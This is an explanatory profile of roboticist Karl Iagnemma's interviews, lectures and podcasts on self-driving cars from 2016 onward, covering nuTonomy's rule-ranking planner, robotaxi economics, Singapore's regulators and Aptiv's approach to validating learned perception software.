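# Karl Iagnemma's interviews, talks and podcasts on driverless cars, 2016 to 2026

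## Who Karl Iagnemma is and where he has spoken

Karl Iagnemma is a roboticist from the Detroit area who ran businesses developing self-driving cars from 2013 to 2024. He co-founded nuTonomy, a start-up from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that began testing robotaxis, fleets of self-driving taxis that riders hail through an app, in Singapore in 2016. After the car-parts maker Aptiv bought nuTonomy, he ran Aptiv's self-driving work and then headed Motional, Aptiv's joint venture with Hyundai. Since November 2024 he has been chief executive of Vecna Robotics, which makes self-driving forklifts and other warehouse machines.

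Throughout those years he gave interviews and lectures and spoke on podcasts and at conferences, mostly about whether the cars would be safe, how the business would grow and what governments should do about it. He also gave years for some of his forecasts, and enough of those years have passed to check them. Motional opened its first commercial driverless service in December 2026, more than two years after he stepped down as chief executive.

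### Career

Iagnemma's father was an engineer in the car industry, and Iagnemma interned at General Motors while a student at the University of Michigan. The internship put him off the industry, which in the early 1990s was "not the place to be if you wanted to develop new technology", he told Rana el Kaliouby in an interview for Affectiva's *Balancing Challenges and Potential* (2019).

Iagnemma went to MIT in 1995 and wrote his doctoral thesis on robots for exploring other planets, he said on the Flyover Labs podcast *Karl Iagnemma, CEO and Co-Founder of nuTonomy* (2017). He received his PhD in 2001 and led MIT's Robotic Mobility Group from then until 2013, according to the dates he gave in Automated Warehouse's *Vecna Robotics names robotics veteran Karl Iagnemma as CEO, obtains funding*. The group studied wheeled robots and worked for carmakers and US government agencies. One early project,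 with Ford, studied cars that a person and a computer take turns driving. The hard part was deciding when the computer should take over and when it should hand back control. Sterling Anderson, the student who worked on the project, later led Tesla's self-driving programme.

His MIT title seems to have lasted longer than those dates suggest. In *Self-Driving Cars*, a podcast for the robotics site Robohub, Nash (2016) introduced him as both a principal research scientist who directs the group and the chief executive of nuTonomy. He was raising money for the company that year, and it is not always easy to tell whether he was speaking as a scientist or as a founder.

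He had started nuTonomy in 2013 with Emilio Frazzoli, an MIT colleague who became its chief technology officer. The company wrote software and put it into other companies' cars, with offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Singapore. By 2017 it had about 120 people. It had raised about $20 million, and Iagnemma later told Automated Warehouse that the founders "saw that we needed billions to proceed". That shortage largely explains the two moves that followed.

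Aptiv, recently renamed from Delphi, bought nuTonomy in late 2017. The price was $450 million according to SiliconANGLE's *Industrial automation startup Vecna Robotics raises $14.5M, appoints new CEO* (2024), $405 million according to Automated Warehouse, and $400 million according to the description of a lecture Iagnemma gave at MIT, reproduced by VoiceRank. Iagnemma became President of Aptiv Autonomous Mobility, his title in Aptiv's *Global Road Safety Week*. The hosts of Autonocast (2017), a podcast about the self-driving industry, still introduced him as nuTonomy's president that December.

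Iagnemma says the search for "an even bigger partner" began in 2019. That partner was Hyundai, and in 2020 he became president and chief executive of Motional, its $4 billion venture with Aptiv. In May 2024 Hyundai bought Motional shares from Aptiv for $448 million. On 18 September, Motional (2024) announced that Iagnemma would immediately "transition to the role of Senior Strategy Advisor" and that its technology chief, Laura Major, would stand in as chief executive. The company gave no reason. Crowe (2025), in *Motional names Laura Major president, CEO of autonomous vehicle business*, wrote more bluntly that he "stepped down".

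Vecna announced his appointment on 13 November 2024. He had invested his own money in the company in 2020, so he had a financial stake in warehouse robots for most of his time at Motional. This stake is relevant when he compares the warehouse robot and driverless car markets.

### How a driverless car works

Engineers usually divide automated driving into stages. UC Riverside's course *Introduction to the Self-driving Stack* covers sensing, perception, motion prediction, planning and control, in that order, along with mapping and localization to determine where the car is.

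Suppose a driverless car comes up to a van stopped halfway across the lane. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detect the van. Perception software turns the sensor data into a picture of the road and the things on it, and labels the shape as a stationary van. Prediction software estimates whether the van is about to pull out. Planning software then selects whether to wait or go round, and control software carries that out through steering, acceleration and braking. Some developers replace these stages with an end-to-end model, a single learned model that turns sensor data into driving commands.

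The sensors on nuTonomy's cars in Singapore overlapped on purpose. The cars had lidars on the roof and around the front bumper, with radar and cameras nearly everywhere else, according to IEEE Spectrum's *After Mastering Singapore’s Streets*. Iagnemma told Dave Kruse of Flyover Labs that in heavy snow a camera sees about as little as a driver does, while radar and lidar may keep working. When he talked to Affectiva about "the policy problem", he meant planning, not government policy.

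A safety driver is a trained person behind the wheel who watches the system and takes over if needed. Iagnemma also uses the term "vehicle operator". In nuTonomy's Singapore cars, the safety driver pressed a dashboard button marked "Autonomous" to hand over to the software, and could also use a red emergency stop button. A car with a safety driver is self-driving but not driverless, because someone sits behind the wheel. Iagnemma did not always make this distinction. In 2019 he told el Kaliouby that people could already experience "a driverless car" in Las Vegas, then said a few sentences later that the cars still had safety drivers.

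A geofence is the mapped boundary that a robotaxi stays inside. Iagnemma told Kruse that a bounded area makes the technical problem easier and lowers the risk of liability, and that on private ground the operator can go further by giving the cars their own lane, fitting them with flashing lights or limiting their speed. nuTonomy's first area, the One-North business district in Singapore, had 6 kilometres of road.

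### Two scales, and two meanings of Level 4

The word "Level" causes more trouble, because Iagnemma's career spans two scales. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, published the older one in 2013, in NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. It runs from 0 to 4:

- Level 0: the driver does everything, perhaps with warnings from the car.
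- Level 1: the car automates single functions, such as cruise control.
- Level 2: at least two functions work together, so that the driver can take hands and feet off the controls but must keep watching the road.
- Level 3: the car drives itself under certain conditions and gives the driver reasonable warning before handing back.
- Level 4: the car does all the driving for an entire trip, with or without anyone inside, and the driver need not be available at any point.

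SAE International, an engineering standards body, had published its own scale by 2014, and the two coexisted for a time. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* lists both among the definitions then under consideration. At SAE Level 4, the automation does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human to take over, as with a robotaxi inside a geofence. At Level 5, the top of the scale, a car drives "under all conditions that a human driver could", according to the definition quoted in the IT Law Wiki's *Automated vehicle*.

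Iagnemma's early interviewers used the older scale of automation, on which Level 4 was the top. In *nuTonomy to Test World's First Fully Autonomous Taxi Service in Singapore* (2016), Ackerman wrote of "full, level 4 autonomy" and quoted NHTSA's wording. He meant a car that takes you where you want to go. NHTSA issued a new policy that autumn, the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), and by February 2017 Kruse was asking Iagnemma when he could buy a "level five" car. Anyone who reads the 2016 interview with today's Level 4 in mind will think Ackerman meant less than he did.

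Iagnemma told Automated Warehouse in 2024 that nuTonomy had "launched the first fully Level 4 self-driving vehicles in urban environments", but those cars had a person at the wheel who sometimes had to take over. They could still count as Level 4 because NHTSA graded a car by what it was designed to do, and a company can test a Level 4 design with a safety driver on board. In 2013 NHTSA knew of no prototype that could manage public roads without one.

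### Where he spoke

The most useful appearances are the three that left his answers in print: Ackerman's interview, the Flyover Labs transcript and Affectiva's edited interview. Ackerman's interview was out by 5 April 2016, when Hackett (2016) quoted from it in Fortune.

The MIT lecture is on video and runs just under an hour, according to Let's Play Index's *Karl Iagnemma & Oscar Beijbom (Aptiv Autonomous Mobility)*. Iagnemma shared it with Oscar Beijbom, who led machine learning at Aptiv. A timed outline has Iagnemma speaking for roughly the first 26 minutes and Beijbom from then until questions begin at 43:17, so readers can tell whose claims are whose. The lecture dates from 2019, because a notice on a Tesla owners' forum, *Lex Fridman - 4 week MIT course Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, gives the course's start date as Monday 7 January, which matches that year.

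Other podcasts are available as audio with show notes, including Siemens' *Building an Autonomous Future* and a second Autonocast episode, taped at CES, the Las Vegas electronics show. Two conference sessions are known from their announcements. Autoblog (2016) advertised Iagnemma's appearance at its UPSHIFT conference in Detroit. All Global News' *Karl Iagnemma & Chris Urmson at TC Sessions* reposts TechCrunch's notice of a session with Urmson, who runs the self-driving company Aurora, and All Global News' *TC Sessions* (2021) gives the date.

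| Date | Venue | His post at the time | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 5 April 2016 | IEEE Spectrum, interview with Ackerman | Chief executive, nuTonomy | Published questions and answers |
| 9 July 2016 | Robohub podcast, with Nash | Chief executive, nuTonomy; research scientist, MIT | Audio and show notes |
| 6 October 2016 | UPSHIFT, Detroit, hosted by Autoblog | Chief executive, nuTonomy | Announcement only |
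| January 2017 | IEEE Spectrum, print feature | Chief executive, nuTonomy | One quotation in a news report |
| 14 February 2017 | Flyover Labs podcast | Chief executive, nuTonomy | Transcript with many errors |
| 19 December 2017 | Autonocast, episode 36 | President, nuTonomy, after the sale to Aptiv | Audio and show notes |
| 2018 | Emotion AI Summit, panel | President, Aptiv Autonomous Mobility | A photograph and a mention by Affectiva |
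| Early 2019 | MIT lecture with Oscar Beijbom | President, Aptiv Autonomous Mobility | Video; timed outline at VoiceRank |
| 2 July 2019 | Affectiva Asks podcast | President, Aptiv Autonomous Mobility | Published questions and answers; audio from Affectiva |
| December 2019 | The Future Car Podcast, from Siemens | President, Aptiv Autonomous Mobility | Audio and show notes |
| 23 January 2020 | Autonocast, episode 169, at CES | President, Aptiv Autonomous Mobility | Audio and show notes |
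| 9 June 2021 | TC Sessions: Mobility, with Chris Urmson | President and chief executive, Motional | Announcement only, reposted by All Global News |
| November 2024 | Automated Warehouse | Chief executive, Vecna Robotics | Quotations in a news report |

### How far to trust the record

Iagnemma had something to sell nearly every time he spoke. Motional's *Driving Towards a Driverless Future* says openly that his goal as its chief executive was to show the public that driverless vehicles are the safest and most trustworthy way to get around a city. Some of his hosts had something to sell too. Affectiva makes software that reads the emotions of people in cars, and its interview ends with el Kaliouby asking whether he would recommend the company's own conference, which he does. Hard follow-up questions are unlikely in that setting. His admissions deserve more weight than his promises. An example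 is his admission to Kruse in 2017 that no company yet had a system it would feel comfortable running on difficult city streets without a driver.

The number of articles also overstates how much he said, because three of them draw on one interview. The one line from him in IEEE Spectrum's January 2017 feature repeats, almost word for word, what he had told Ackerman the year before, and Hackett's quotation comes from that conversation too. Doug Parker, nuTonomy's chief operating officer, does most of the talking in the 2017 feature, and the remarks about machine learning are his, not Iagnemma's.

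Even a full transcript can contain errors. Flyover Labs' version has "roller taxi" for "robo taxi" at one point, which is harmless. In the same transcript, Iagnemma imagines a car salesman offering a self-driving package for $62,000. That figure is probably a mishearing, because a little later he says that an average buyer might pay $3,000 to $7,000 and that nobody would pay $20,000.

Job titles can also be wrong, so the date of a recording is a better guide to whom Iagnemma was speaking for than its headline. Siemens recorded its podcast in December 2019, when he was still at Aptiv, but published it under the title "CEO Motional". The World Economic Forum, which published an article of his on the ethics of self-driving cars, lists him on its author page as chief executive of Motional and, further down, as "now president of Aptiv Autonomous Mobility".

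Show notes and announcements are weak evidence of what Iagnemma said. Siemens' notes show that the host, Ed Bernardon, asked at 22:47 about plans for removing the human backup, but they do not include the answer. The UPSHIFT and TechCrunch sessions have no public transcript, and an announcement shows only that the organisers expected him to appear.

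## The nuTonomy years, 2016 to 2017: checkable rules, taxis first, and Singapore

Most of what Iagnemma argued over these two years is already in Ackerman's interview from spring 2016. nuTonomy then had a core team of 25 and hoped to give rides in Singapore by the end of the year.

### The safety argument

Iagnemma started from the view that a driverless car has to be safe, but that safety alone will not make people want to use it. He said it must also drive "in some sense the way a human drives", and that human drivers break the rules of the road almost every time they drive, though in a principled and safe way. A car that never crossed a line would often get stuck behind delivery vans, so nuTonomy gave its software the ability to break a traffic rule when necessary.

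Iagnemma's answer for keeping this rule-breaking under control was formal logic, a way of writing driving rules in mathematical form so that engineers can check software against them. Engineers first list the rules of the road and preferences about how people drive, then rank them from things the car must never do, such as hitting something, to things it should do if it can. Algorithms translate the ranked list into logical structures, and engineers verify that those structures match the list exactly. Programmers can instead write the car's decisions by hand, but Iagnemma thought it was very hard to be sure that a large hand-written set matched what its writers intended.

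He called this a "middle ground" in ASME's *Gear Up for Driverless Taxis*, from the same spring. He said that hard-coded decisions make a car brittle and that relying on machine learning alone "results in a black box system that is difficult to validate". He said the techniques came from the aerospace industry, and he believed that no one else in the car business was using them.

He also thought his colleagues were too quick to say that a car should "drive like a human", because people drive in very different ways. He told Ackerman that they really meant an "average, reasonable, confident, safe driver". He expected that some passengers would dislike even that, and that companies would eventually let riders adjust the driving style while safety stayed fixed.

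nuTonomy's own cars did not yet drive like that. When a reporter rode in one for IEEE Spectrum's January 2017 feature, it slowed to a crawl at the faintest sign that a pedestrian might step out, and the safety driver sometimes had to take over to get it moving. By Iagnemma's own standard, caution like that was not enough.

### How the car picks a path

The Spectrum feature describes the rule hierarchy. "Don't hit pedestrians" comes first, followed by not hitting other vehicles, then objects. Maintaining speed and staying on the car's side of the centre line rank lower, and passenger comfort lower still. The car tries to obey every rule and, when it cannot, breaks the least important ones first.

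To find paths to compare, the car used an algorithm called RRT*, which Frazzoli helped to develop at MIT. It is an improved version of RRT, short for rapidly exploring random tree. Both versions repeatedly pick a random point on the road ahead and, if the car could steer there from a point already in the tree, add it as a new branch. After adding each point, RRT* also reroutes any nearby branches that the point improves, so the best path gets better the longer the computer runs.

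Frazzoli and his colleagues had combined this search with a ranked list of rules before nuTonomy had a car on the road. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) wrote each rule in temporal logic, which can express a requirement that must hold at every moment of a trip. Their software penalizes a path for each stretch that breaks a rule. The penalty is the stretch's duration multiplied by the rule's weight, or a flat amount for crossing a line. The software adds up the penalties separately for each rank, so a path's score is a list of numbers with the most important rank first.

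In one simulation, the top-ranked rule was to keep off the pavement and the second was not to cross a solid centre line. The rules to drive in the correct direction and not to cross a dotted line shared third place. An early path scored (0, 2, 48.1) because it crossed a solid line twice. With more computing time, the software found a path that scored (0, 1, 25.17). The software compares scores by the first number that differs, so the second path would have won even if its last number had been 500. The team also ran the software on a golf cart at the National University of Singapore. Driving at about 10 kilometres an hour, the cart pulled into the oncoming lane, passed a stalled car and returned to its own side.

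Suppose a stopped car blocks part of the lane and nothing is coming the other way. The table applies Spectrum's ranking to three possible paths and counts each rule as either kept or broken. Spectrum lists speed and the centre line together, but the table ranks speed higher because the feature describes the car crossing the line to keep its speed.

| Rule, most important first | Wait behind the car | Cross the centre line | Squeeze past and hit the car |
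|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hit pedestrians | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Don't hit other vehicles | Kept | Kept | Broken: path rejected |
| Don't hit objects | Kept | Kept | – |
| Maintain speed when safe | Broken: path rejected | Kept | – |
| Don't cross the centre line | – | Broken, but no other path is left | – |
| Give a comfortable ride | – | No longer matters | – |

The car crosses the centre line, even though crossing breaks a traffic law and waiting does not. If a bus were coming the other way, the car would wait, because crossing would mean hitting the bus. If the engineers had ranked the centre line above speed, the car would wait even with the road empty, for as long as the other car stayed there.

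nuTonomy's engineers later published a fuller account of the method. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, treat each rule as a measure of how badly a path breaks it. A rule for a 45 km/h limit, for example, can count the time spent above 45, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. They also planned paths past a stationary vehicle under two different rankings. With clearance ranked above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. With the two swapped, it stayed in its lane and passed closer than the clearance rule allowed.

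Their production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that it would take about 200 to cover Massachusetts or Singapore completely, including rules as minor as "do not scare farm animals". Researchers still use the approach. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, ranks groups of rules and changes the order to suit different traffic conditions.

### What a proof leaves open

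Iagnemma made a fairly narrow claim to Ackerman, that the logical structures match the rules. That is no help if the rules are wrong. The Spectrum feature went further, describing "provable guarantees" that the car would obey its safety rules even in situations for which it was otherwise unprepared. Reyes Castro and colleagues proved a more limited result, that the path converges on the one that breaks the rules least as the number of sampled points grows without end. A real car has to stop sampling and drive, possibly before it has found that path. In their simulation, the early path crossed a solid line one more time than it needed to.

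Gill Pratt, chief executive of the Toyota Research Institute, raised a different objection in the feature. He agreed that the promise of formal methods is "provable correctness", but said they are harder to apply where human-driven and autonomous cars share the road, presumably because a proof needs assumptions about what everyone else will do. A proof that assumes oncoming drivers stay in their lane does not cover one who drifts out of it. If the engineers assume that drivers may do anything, hardly any path counts as safe and the car barely moves. Iagnemma had run into the same problem, and said in Fox Business' *Self-Driving Car Startup Bringing its Fleet to Boston* that the most difficult thing was that even if a car follows the rules, sometimes "human drivers have other ideas".

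Perception leaves a larger gap. If the perception software misses a cyclist, the planner can choose a path that breaks no rule in the scene it was given and still hits the cyclist. The 2013 golf cart detected obstacles with laser range finders and took its lanes from a prepared map, and the proof covered neither. nuTonomy also interpreted its sensor data with machine learning, the kind of black box that Iagnemma did not want in planning.

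Iagnemma said in The Hindu's *Self-driving cars and prospects for India* (September 2016) that some accidents would probably be the fault of the hardware or software. On 18 October, a nuTonomy car carrying two safety engineers hit a lorry in Singapore, breaking one of the highest rules on the car's list. Nobody was hurt. According to the motoring site Torque, the company blamed an "extremely rare combination of software anomalies" that affected how the car detected and responded to other vehicles when changing lanes. That wording could cover planning as well as perception, so it is unclear which stage failed.

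Doug Parker, nuTonomy's chief operating officer, made a more modest and arguably better case for formal logic in the Spectrum feature. He said that after an accident, the company could easily find out whether the car had done the right thing and, if not, why.

### Ethical decisions

Ackerman also asked how the cars would make "ethical" decisions in an emergency. Iagnemma replied that nuTonomy had no procedure for this and he knew of no other group that did. He pointed out that human drivers cannot always make a reasonable ethical choice in time either, so the question puts a heavier burden on the car than on a person. He still expected the public to hold cars to a higher standard, "or most people won't accept the technology". He said this might be unfair but was not necessarily wrong.

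His answer was candid, but it overlooked that his own method ranks pedestrians above vehicles, which is already an ethical decision, made by engineers long before any emergency. Censi and colleagues tested a harder case in 2019. They gave the planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When their rules treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave it more distance to brake. When the rules ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side. The second choice means a faster impact but leaves the company less exposed to blame. Censi and colleagues argued that regulation, not engineers, should settle such questions after a public debate.

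### Taxis before private cars

Iagnemma told Ackerman that a private buyer might pay a couple of thousand dollars for a self-driving system as an option, which limits what a carmaker can spend on sensors and computers. In a taxi, he argued, the system competes with the cost of a human driver.

Iagnemma told Flyover Labs in February 2017 that the driver accounts for roughly one-third to two-thirds of the cost of a taxi trip. If drivers cost $100,000 a year, an operator could put tens of thousands of dollars of equipment on the car and still save money. Equipment costing $50,000, for example, would pay for itself in six months.

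Frazzoli made much the same calculation in a lecture at MIT, *Emilio Frazzoli, CTO, nuTonomy*. He assumed three drivers per car for a round-the-clock service and also arrived at about $100,000 a year. He valued ten years of not having to drive at about $20,000 for a private owner, and thought the equipment could cost no more than a few thousand dollars to leave room for a profit.

A taxi company can also choose where its cars go. Iagnemma told ASME that nuTonomy could get very good at driving in Singapore without worrying "whether someone might take our car to Kuala Lumpur for the weekend". He concluded that people would ride in robotaxis several years before they could own a driverless car, and told Flyover Labs he would be surprised to see one on sale before 2025. He called Tesla the "wild card" because it was promising such features much sooner, though he expected them to work only some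 of the time. In Eco-Business' *World’s first driverless taxi system comes to Singapore*, he predicted that owning a car would become so much more expensive than riding that many city dwellers would give up their cars.

A self-driving taxi makes financial sense only once the driver has gone, because until then the operator pays for both the equipment and the wages. During its trial with the ride-hailing company Grab, nuTonomy had two employees in each car, a safety driver and a support engineer. Some labour costs would remain after the drivers had gone, because nuTonomy planned to have people supervise the cars remotely.

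His account of where the taxis would start also became more cautious. In the 2016 interview he presented dense city streets as the problem nuTonomy was built to solve. That September he suggested to The Hindu that the cars might first run between an airport and a business district. In February 2017 he told Flyover Labs that a person's first ride would probably be at a shopping mall, an amusement park or a closed campus. He said such places are easier for the software. They are also a much smaller market than a city.

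### Singapore and the United States

"Singapore is completely aligned behind this technology," Iagnemma told Ackerman. "They want it to happen, and they're going to make sure it does." Ackerman paraphrased him as describing the United States as a huge market that had no consistent regulatory framework and whose government agencies were frustrating to work with. In other interviews, Iagnemma also gave practical reasons for choosing Singapore, including good roads, favourable weather and drivers who follow the rules.

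He also had a financial reason to speak well of the government. nuTonomy's investors included EDBI, the investment arm of Singapore's Economic Development Board, according to *Self-Driving Cars Will Soon Hit the Streets of Boston* (Kokalitcheva, 2016).

Singapore's officials were more cautious than Iagnemma made them sound. The Land Transport Authority signed a testing agreement with nuTonomy on 1 August 2016, but its chief executive, Chew Men Leong, expected deployment to take "quite a few years", as quoted in GovInsider's *Singapore trials driverless pods to solve last mile problem*. The following February, the transport minister, Khaw Boon Wan, told parliament that industry experts expected the technology to be ready for widespread use in about 10 to 15 years. *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2017) listed fallen branches, jaywalkers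 and heavy rain among the things the cars still had to handle. New legislation let the minister limit where and when trials took place, with five years set aside to assess the results, according to Gulf Times' *Self driving vehicle trials allowed on Singapore roads*.

So nuTonomy had a national government willing to approve tests, which was valuable to a small company. Nothing the officials said suggests that they would approve a service before the cars were ready. American regulation did not keep nuTonomy off the road for long. In November 2016 the company announced it would start testing in Boston by the end of the year, with a single Renault Zoe. "We know that if we can drive well in Boston, can drive well anywhere," Iagnemma told Fox Business.

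### The 2018 forecast

In April 2016 Iagnemma would not give ASME a launch date and said only that it would be "sooner than people think". By August nuTonomy was working towards a service in Singapore in 2018, according to the Land Transport Authority's *LTA to Launch Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Trials* (2016). Later that month the company began giving rides to invited passengers in six cars, each with a person ready to take over, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *The winner in the race for autonomous taxis*. When Grab joined the trial, Iagnemma himself said that nuTonomy was preparing for "commercial launch in 2018". The company expected to have 75 vehicles that year and to cover the whole island by 2020, GovInsider reported.

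The Monitor reported nuTonomy's goal as a fully autonomous fleet by 2018. In the January 2017 feature, Parker described an easier plan for a service around One-North, open to all of Grab's customers, with a safety driver in each taxi at first. Only Parker's version fits comfortably with Iagnemma's admission a month later that no company was ready to go driverless on difficult streets.

Singapore had neither by the end of 2018. In July of that year Puthucheary (2018), in *Oral Reply by Senior Minister of State for Transport Dr Janil Puthucheary*, told parliament that fourteen autonomous vehicles across all developers had permission to run trials, and that each had to carry a safety driver. The Land Transport Authority would waive that requirement only once a developer had "convincingly proven" its technology. In November a director at the authority still described trials in designated areas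 with a safety driver always on board (Lam, 2018, *Autonomous vehicles must pass safety test before being allowed in trial areas*). By January 2019 the government was planning a pilot deployment for the early 2020s, according to the authority's *Singapore Develops Provisional National Standards to Guide Development of Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2019).

nuTonomy belonged to Aptiv by then, and Aptiv's commercial programme was in Las Vegas. Aptiv's *From Boston to Singapore* refers to the work with Grab as a pilot. In 2026 Singapore still had only a small number of vehicles on trial in the residential district of Punggol, as Chua (2026), in *Speech by Louis Chua on Accelerating Autonomous Vehicle Rollout*, told parliament.

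Singapore, the city Iagnemma had expected to be first, had held only one autonomous taxi trial by January 2024, according to *Written Reply to Parliamentary Questions on Roll-Out of Autonomous Buses and Taxis* (Chee, 2024). Asked what was holding the technology back, the minister cited perception and sensing in complex traffic and bad weather, problems that nuTonomy's formal logic had never covered.

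## The Aptiv years, 2017 to early 2020: testing learned software and carrying passengers

Formal logic could check the driving decisions of nuTonomy's cars, but the cars relied on machine learning to perceive the road. Iagnemma discussed that gap in a guest lecture he gave at MIT with Oscar Beijbom. The course notice, *Lex Fridman*, lists four weeks of classes starting 7 January 2019, so the lecture took place between then and 1 February.

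In *Karl Iagnemma & Oscar Beijbom (Aptiv Autonomous Mobility)*, Iagnemma explained why learned software is hard to trust, and Beijbom then described such software that his team had built. The transcript does not label the speakers during questions, though it is often clear who is answering.

### Why one learned model was not enough

Iagnemma said that a few years earlier, people in the field had expected an end-to-end model to do all the driving, "from pixels to actuator commands". He said he had never believed it, because even if engineers could train such a model to drive well, they would find it very hard to convince themselves that it was safe.

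Iagnemma still wanted to use learning, because driving involves functions too complicated to write down as equations, and neural networks can approximate them. He wanted engineers to use the networks as parts of a larger system and make firmer claims about the rest.

Beijbom came from computer vision and was more drawn to end-to-end learning. When he first saw a standard perception system, he wondered why it had so many steps. His team trained one network to do a whole section of it, from raw lidar points to boxes around the objects on the road. This network is easier to test than one that drives the car, because people can label where the objects really are and compare its boxes with those labels.

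The network, PointPillars, was fast because Beijbom's team divided the space around the car into vertical columns instead of small cubes. An earlier network, VoxelNet, learned a description of the points in each cube and then combined the cubes with a slow three-dimensional calculation, so it processed only about five scans a second. PointPillars learned one description per column and laid the descriptions out as a flat image that a standard image network could process. It ran at over 60 scans a second and had the best overall score of any published method on KITTI, a public driving benchmark. It still missed a child on a bicycle in one of the examples Beijbom showed.

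### Data, implementation and algorithm

Iagnemma said engineers have to trust a neural network's training data, implementation and algorithm before they trust the network in a car.

His example of bad data was a company that wants to run cars day and night but trains the network only on daytime recordings. Labels can also be wrong, since outside contractors usually do the labelling. In Beijbom's example from KITTI, PointPillars detected a man on a ladder whom the human labellers had missed, so scoring the network against their labels would count a correct detection as an error.

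A good network can also fail because of a poor implementation, which more training would not fix. Iagnemma mentioned unreliable hardware and buffer overruns, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory and corrupts adjacent data.

The algorithm fails if a tiny change in its input produces a very different answer. Iagnemma described a picture of a turtle that a network labelled a machine gun after someone added noise too faint for people to notice. The equivalent on the road would be a car mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign because of a piece of duct tape in one corner of the sign. He described these as possible failures and did not say which of them had caused trouble in Aptiv's own cars.

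He also wanted to know why a network had made a particular decision. After a crash, the company might have to explain the car's path to a jury, and he was not sure it could ever do so if a neural network had chosen that path. Doug Parker had recommended formal logic for this purpose in 2017.

### Caging the learning

Iagnemma's solution was what Aptiv sometimes called "caging the learning". In his example, a neural network runs on a powerful computer that may not meet automotive standards and proposes a path for the car. The network is surrounded by a safety system whose behaviour engineers can describe rigorously. If the network proposed passing a van with a hand's width to spare, such a system could reject the path and make the car brake instead.

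In 2016 Iagnemma had wanted to keep black boxes out of planning, but he was now willing to let one generate the path as long as a system that could be checked was able to override it.

Aptiv also kept the rule hierarchy. When a student asked about driving in different countries, Iagnemma said that the company's rulebooks let engineers reorder the rules or change their weights for each city. An engineer who had written every decision by hand for driving on the right would have to reverse them all for Singapore and then check them again. Cities also differ in less obvious ways. nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report* (2018), written for the city of Boston, mentions that Las Vegas bans stopping in the roadway to pick up passengers and that double-parking habits vary from place to place.

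The safety cage, like formal logic, is little help when the perception software misses something on the road. A second, independent way of detecting objects would reduce the risk, but engineers would have to validate that too. Iagnemma did not say how the cage would detect objects.

### How many miles would be enough

Iagnemma cited an estimate by RAND, an American research institute, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it has a lower death rate than human drivers. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−rn). For 95% confidence, that chance has to be no more than 5% for a fleet that is only as safe as human drivers, which makes *n* about 3 divided by the human death rate. American roads have roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *n* is about 275 million. Iagnemma said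 the fleet would have to cover this distance "without a crash", but the calculation is about deaths, and driving that far without any crash would be much stronger evidence of safety.

Aptiv had driven just over a million miles in Las Vegas, less than half of one percent of the total. One of the two speakers estimated that the whole industry had driven 12 to 14 million miles, across hundreds of software versions.

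When the software changes, the miles driven with the old version may no longer count toward validating the new one. Iagnemma said the question of revalidation "keeps a lot of people up at night". He asked what happens if engineers change a single line of code and it turns out to be the most important line in the program. He raised the same worry about moving to a new city, even a similar one.

During questions, the speakers said that Aptiv would combine road driving with simulation and repeated tests on large sets of recorded data to make "ultimately a statistical argument for safety". This differs greatly from proving that software matches a list of rules. It is probably more honest about a car that depends on neural networks, but it also leaves more to judgement. Iagnemma suggested counting close calls, which are far more common than crashes, but that works only if cars with fewer close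 calls also have fewer crashes.

A student from the nuclear industry, where a regulator has to approve changes to safety software, asked whether self-driving cars needed outside approval too. Iagnemma said he did not know and would not be surprised either way. Carmakers had largely certified themselves, and he thought it "certainly not unreasonable" to argue that the enormous cost of a crash gives them the same interest in safety as the public. He spoke much more favorably of the American government than he had in 2016, and praised the Department of Transportation for moving quickly without overstepping.

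### After the death in Arizona

Ten months before the lecture, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had a strong financial incentive to avoid the crash, and the car had a safety driver at the wheel. Iagnemma did not mention the death in the lecture, although it bears directly on his argument about incentives.

nuTonomy's report to Boston covers January to March 2018, the quarter in which the woman died, and does not mention her death either. That is weak evidence of how the company reacted, because the report is a routine account of its own testing in one city. It is more useful on how far the cars still depended on people. nuTonomy told the city that safety drivers had taken over:

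- at some kerbside stops to pick up or drop off passengers
- around emergency vehicles with lights or sirens on
- where police were directing traffic by hand
- when construction vehicles or snowbanks blocked the lane
- when oncoming vehicles or bicycles crossed into the car's lane
- near vehicles that were moving erratically
- on flooded roads

The company reported no collisions in Boston and no "unanticipated failures". It attributed the takeovers to known limitations of the software, and said it told drivers to err on the side of caution, so the car would often have handled the situation without intervention. That may be true, but the report gives no count of takeovers, so Boston could not tell whether the cars were improving.

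### What passengers thought

By December 2017, nuTonomy was also studying passengers. According to the notes for that month's Autonocast episode, *News and Nutonomy*, nuTonomy's latest pilot "looks at consumers rather than algorithms". This was probably the Boston pilot with the ride-hailing company Lyft.

In his lecture with Beijbom, Iagnemma distinguished technical safety, whether the car is safe, from perceived safety, whether the passenger believes it is. A company needs both, because frightened passengers do not come back. He thought perceived safety was probably the harder problem, partly because engineers dislike anything so "squishy".

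Aptiv had about 75 cars in Las Vegas, 30 of them taking passengers through Lyft's app. Lyft customers could accept or decline a self-driving car, and those who accepted gave it an average of 4.95 stars out of 5. Iagnemma treated the score as a rough measure of comfort, efficiency and how safe passengers felt. In his July 2019 interview with Affectiva, he added that the car should show passengers why it acted, for instance that it had swerved to avoid an animal.

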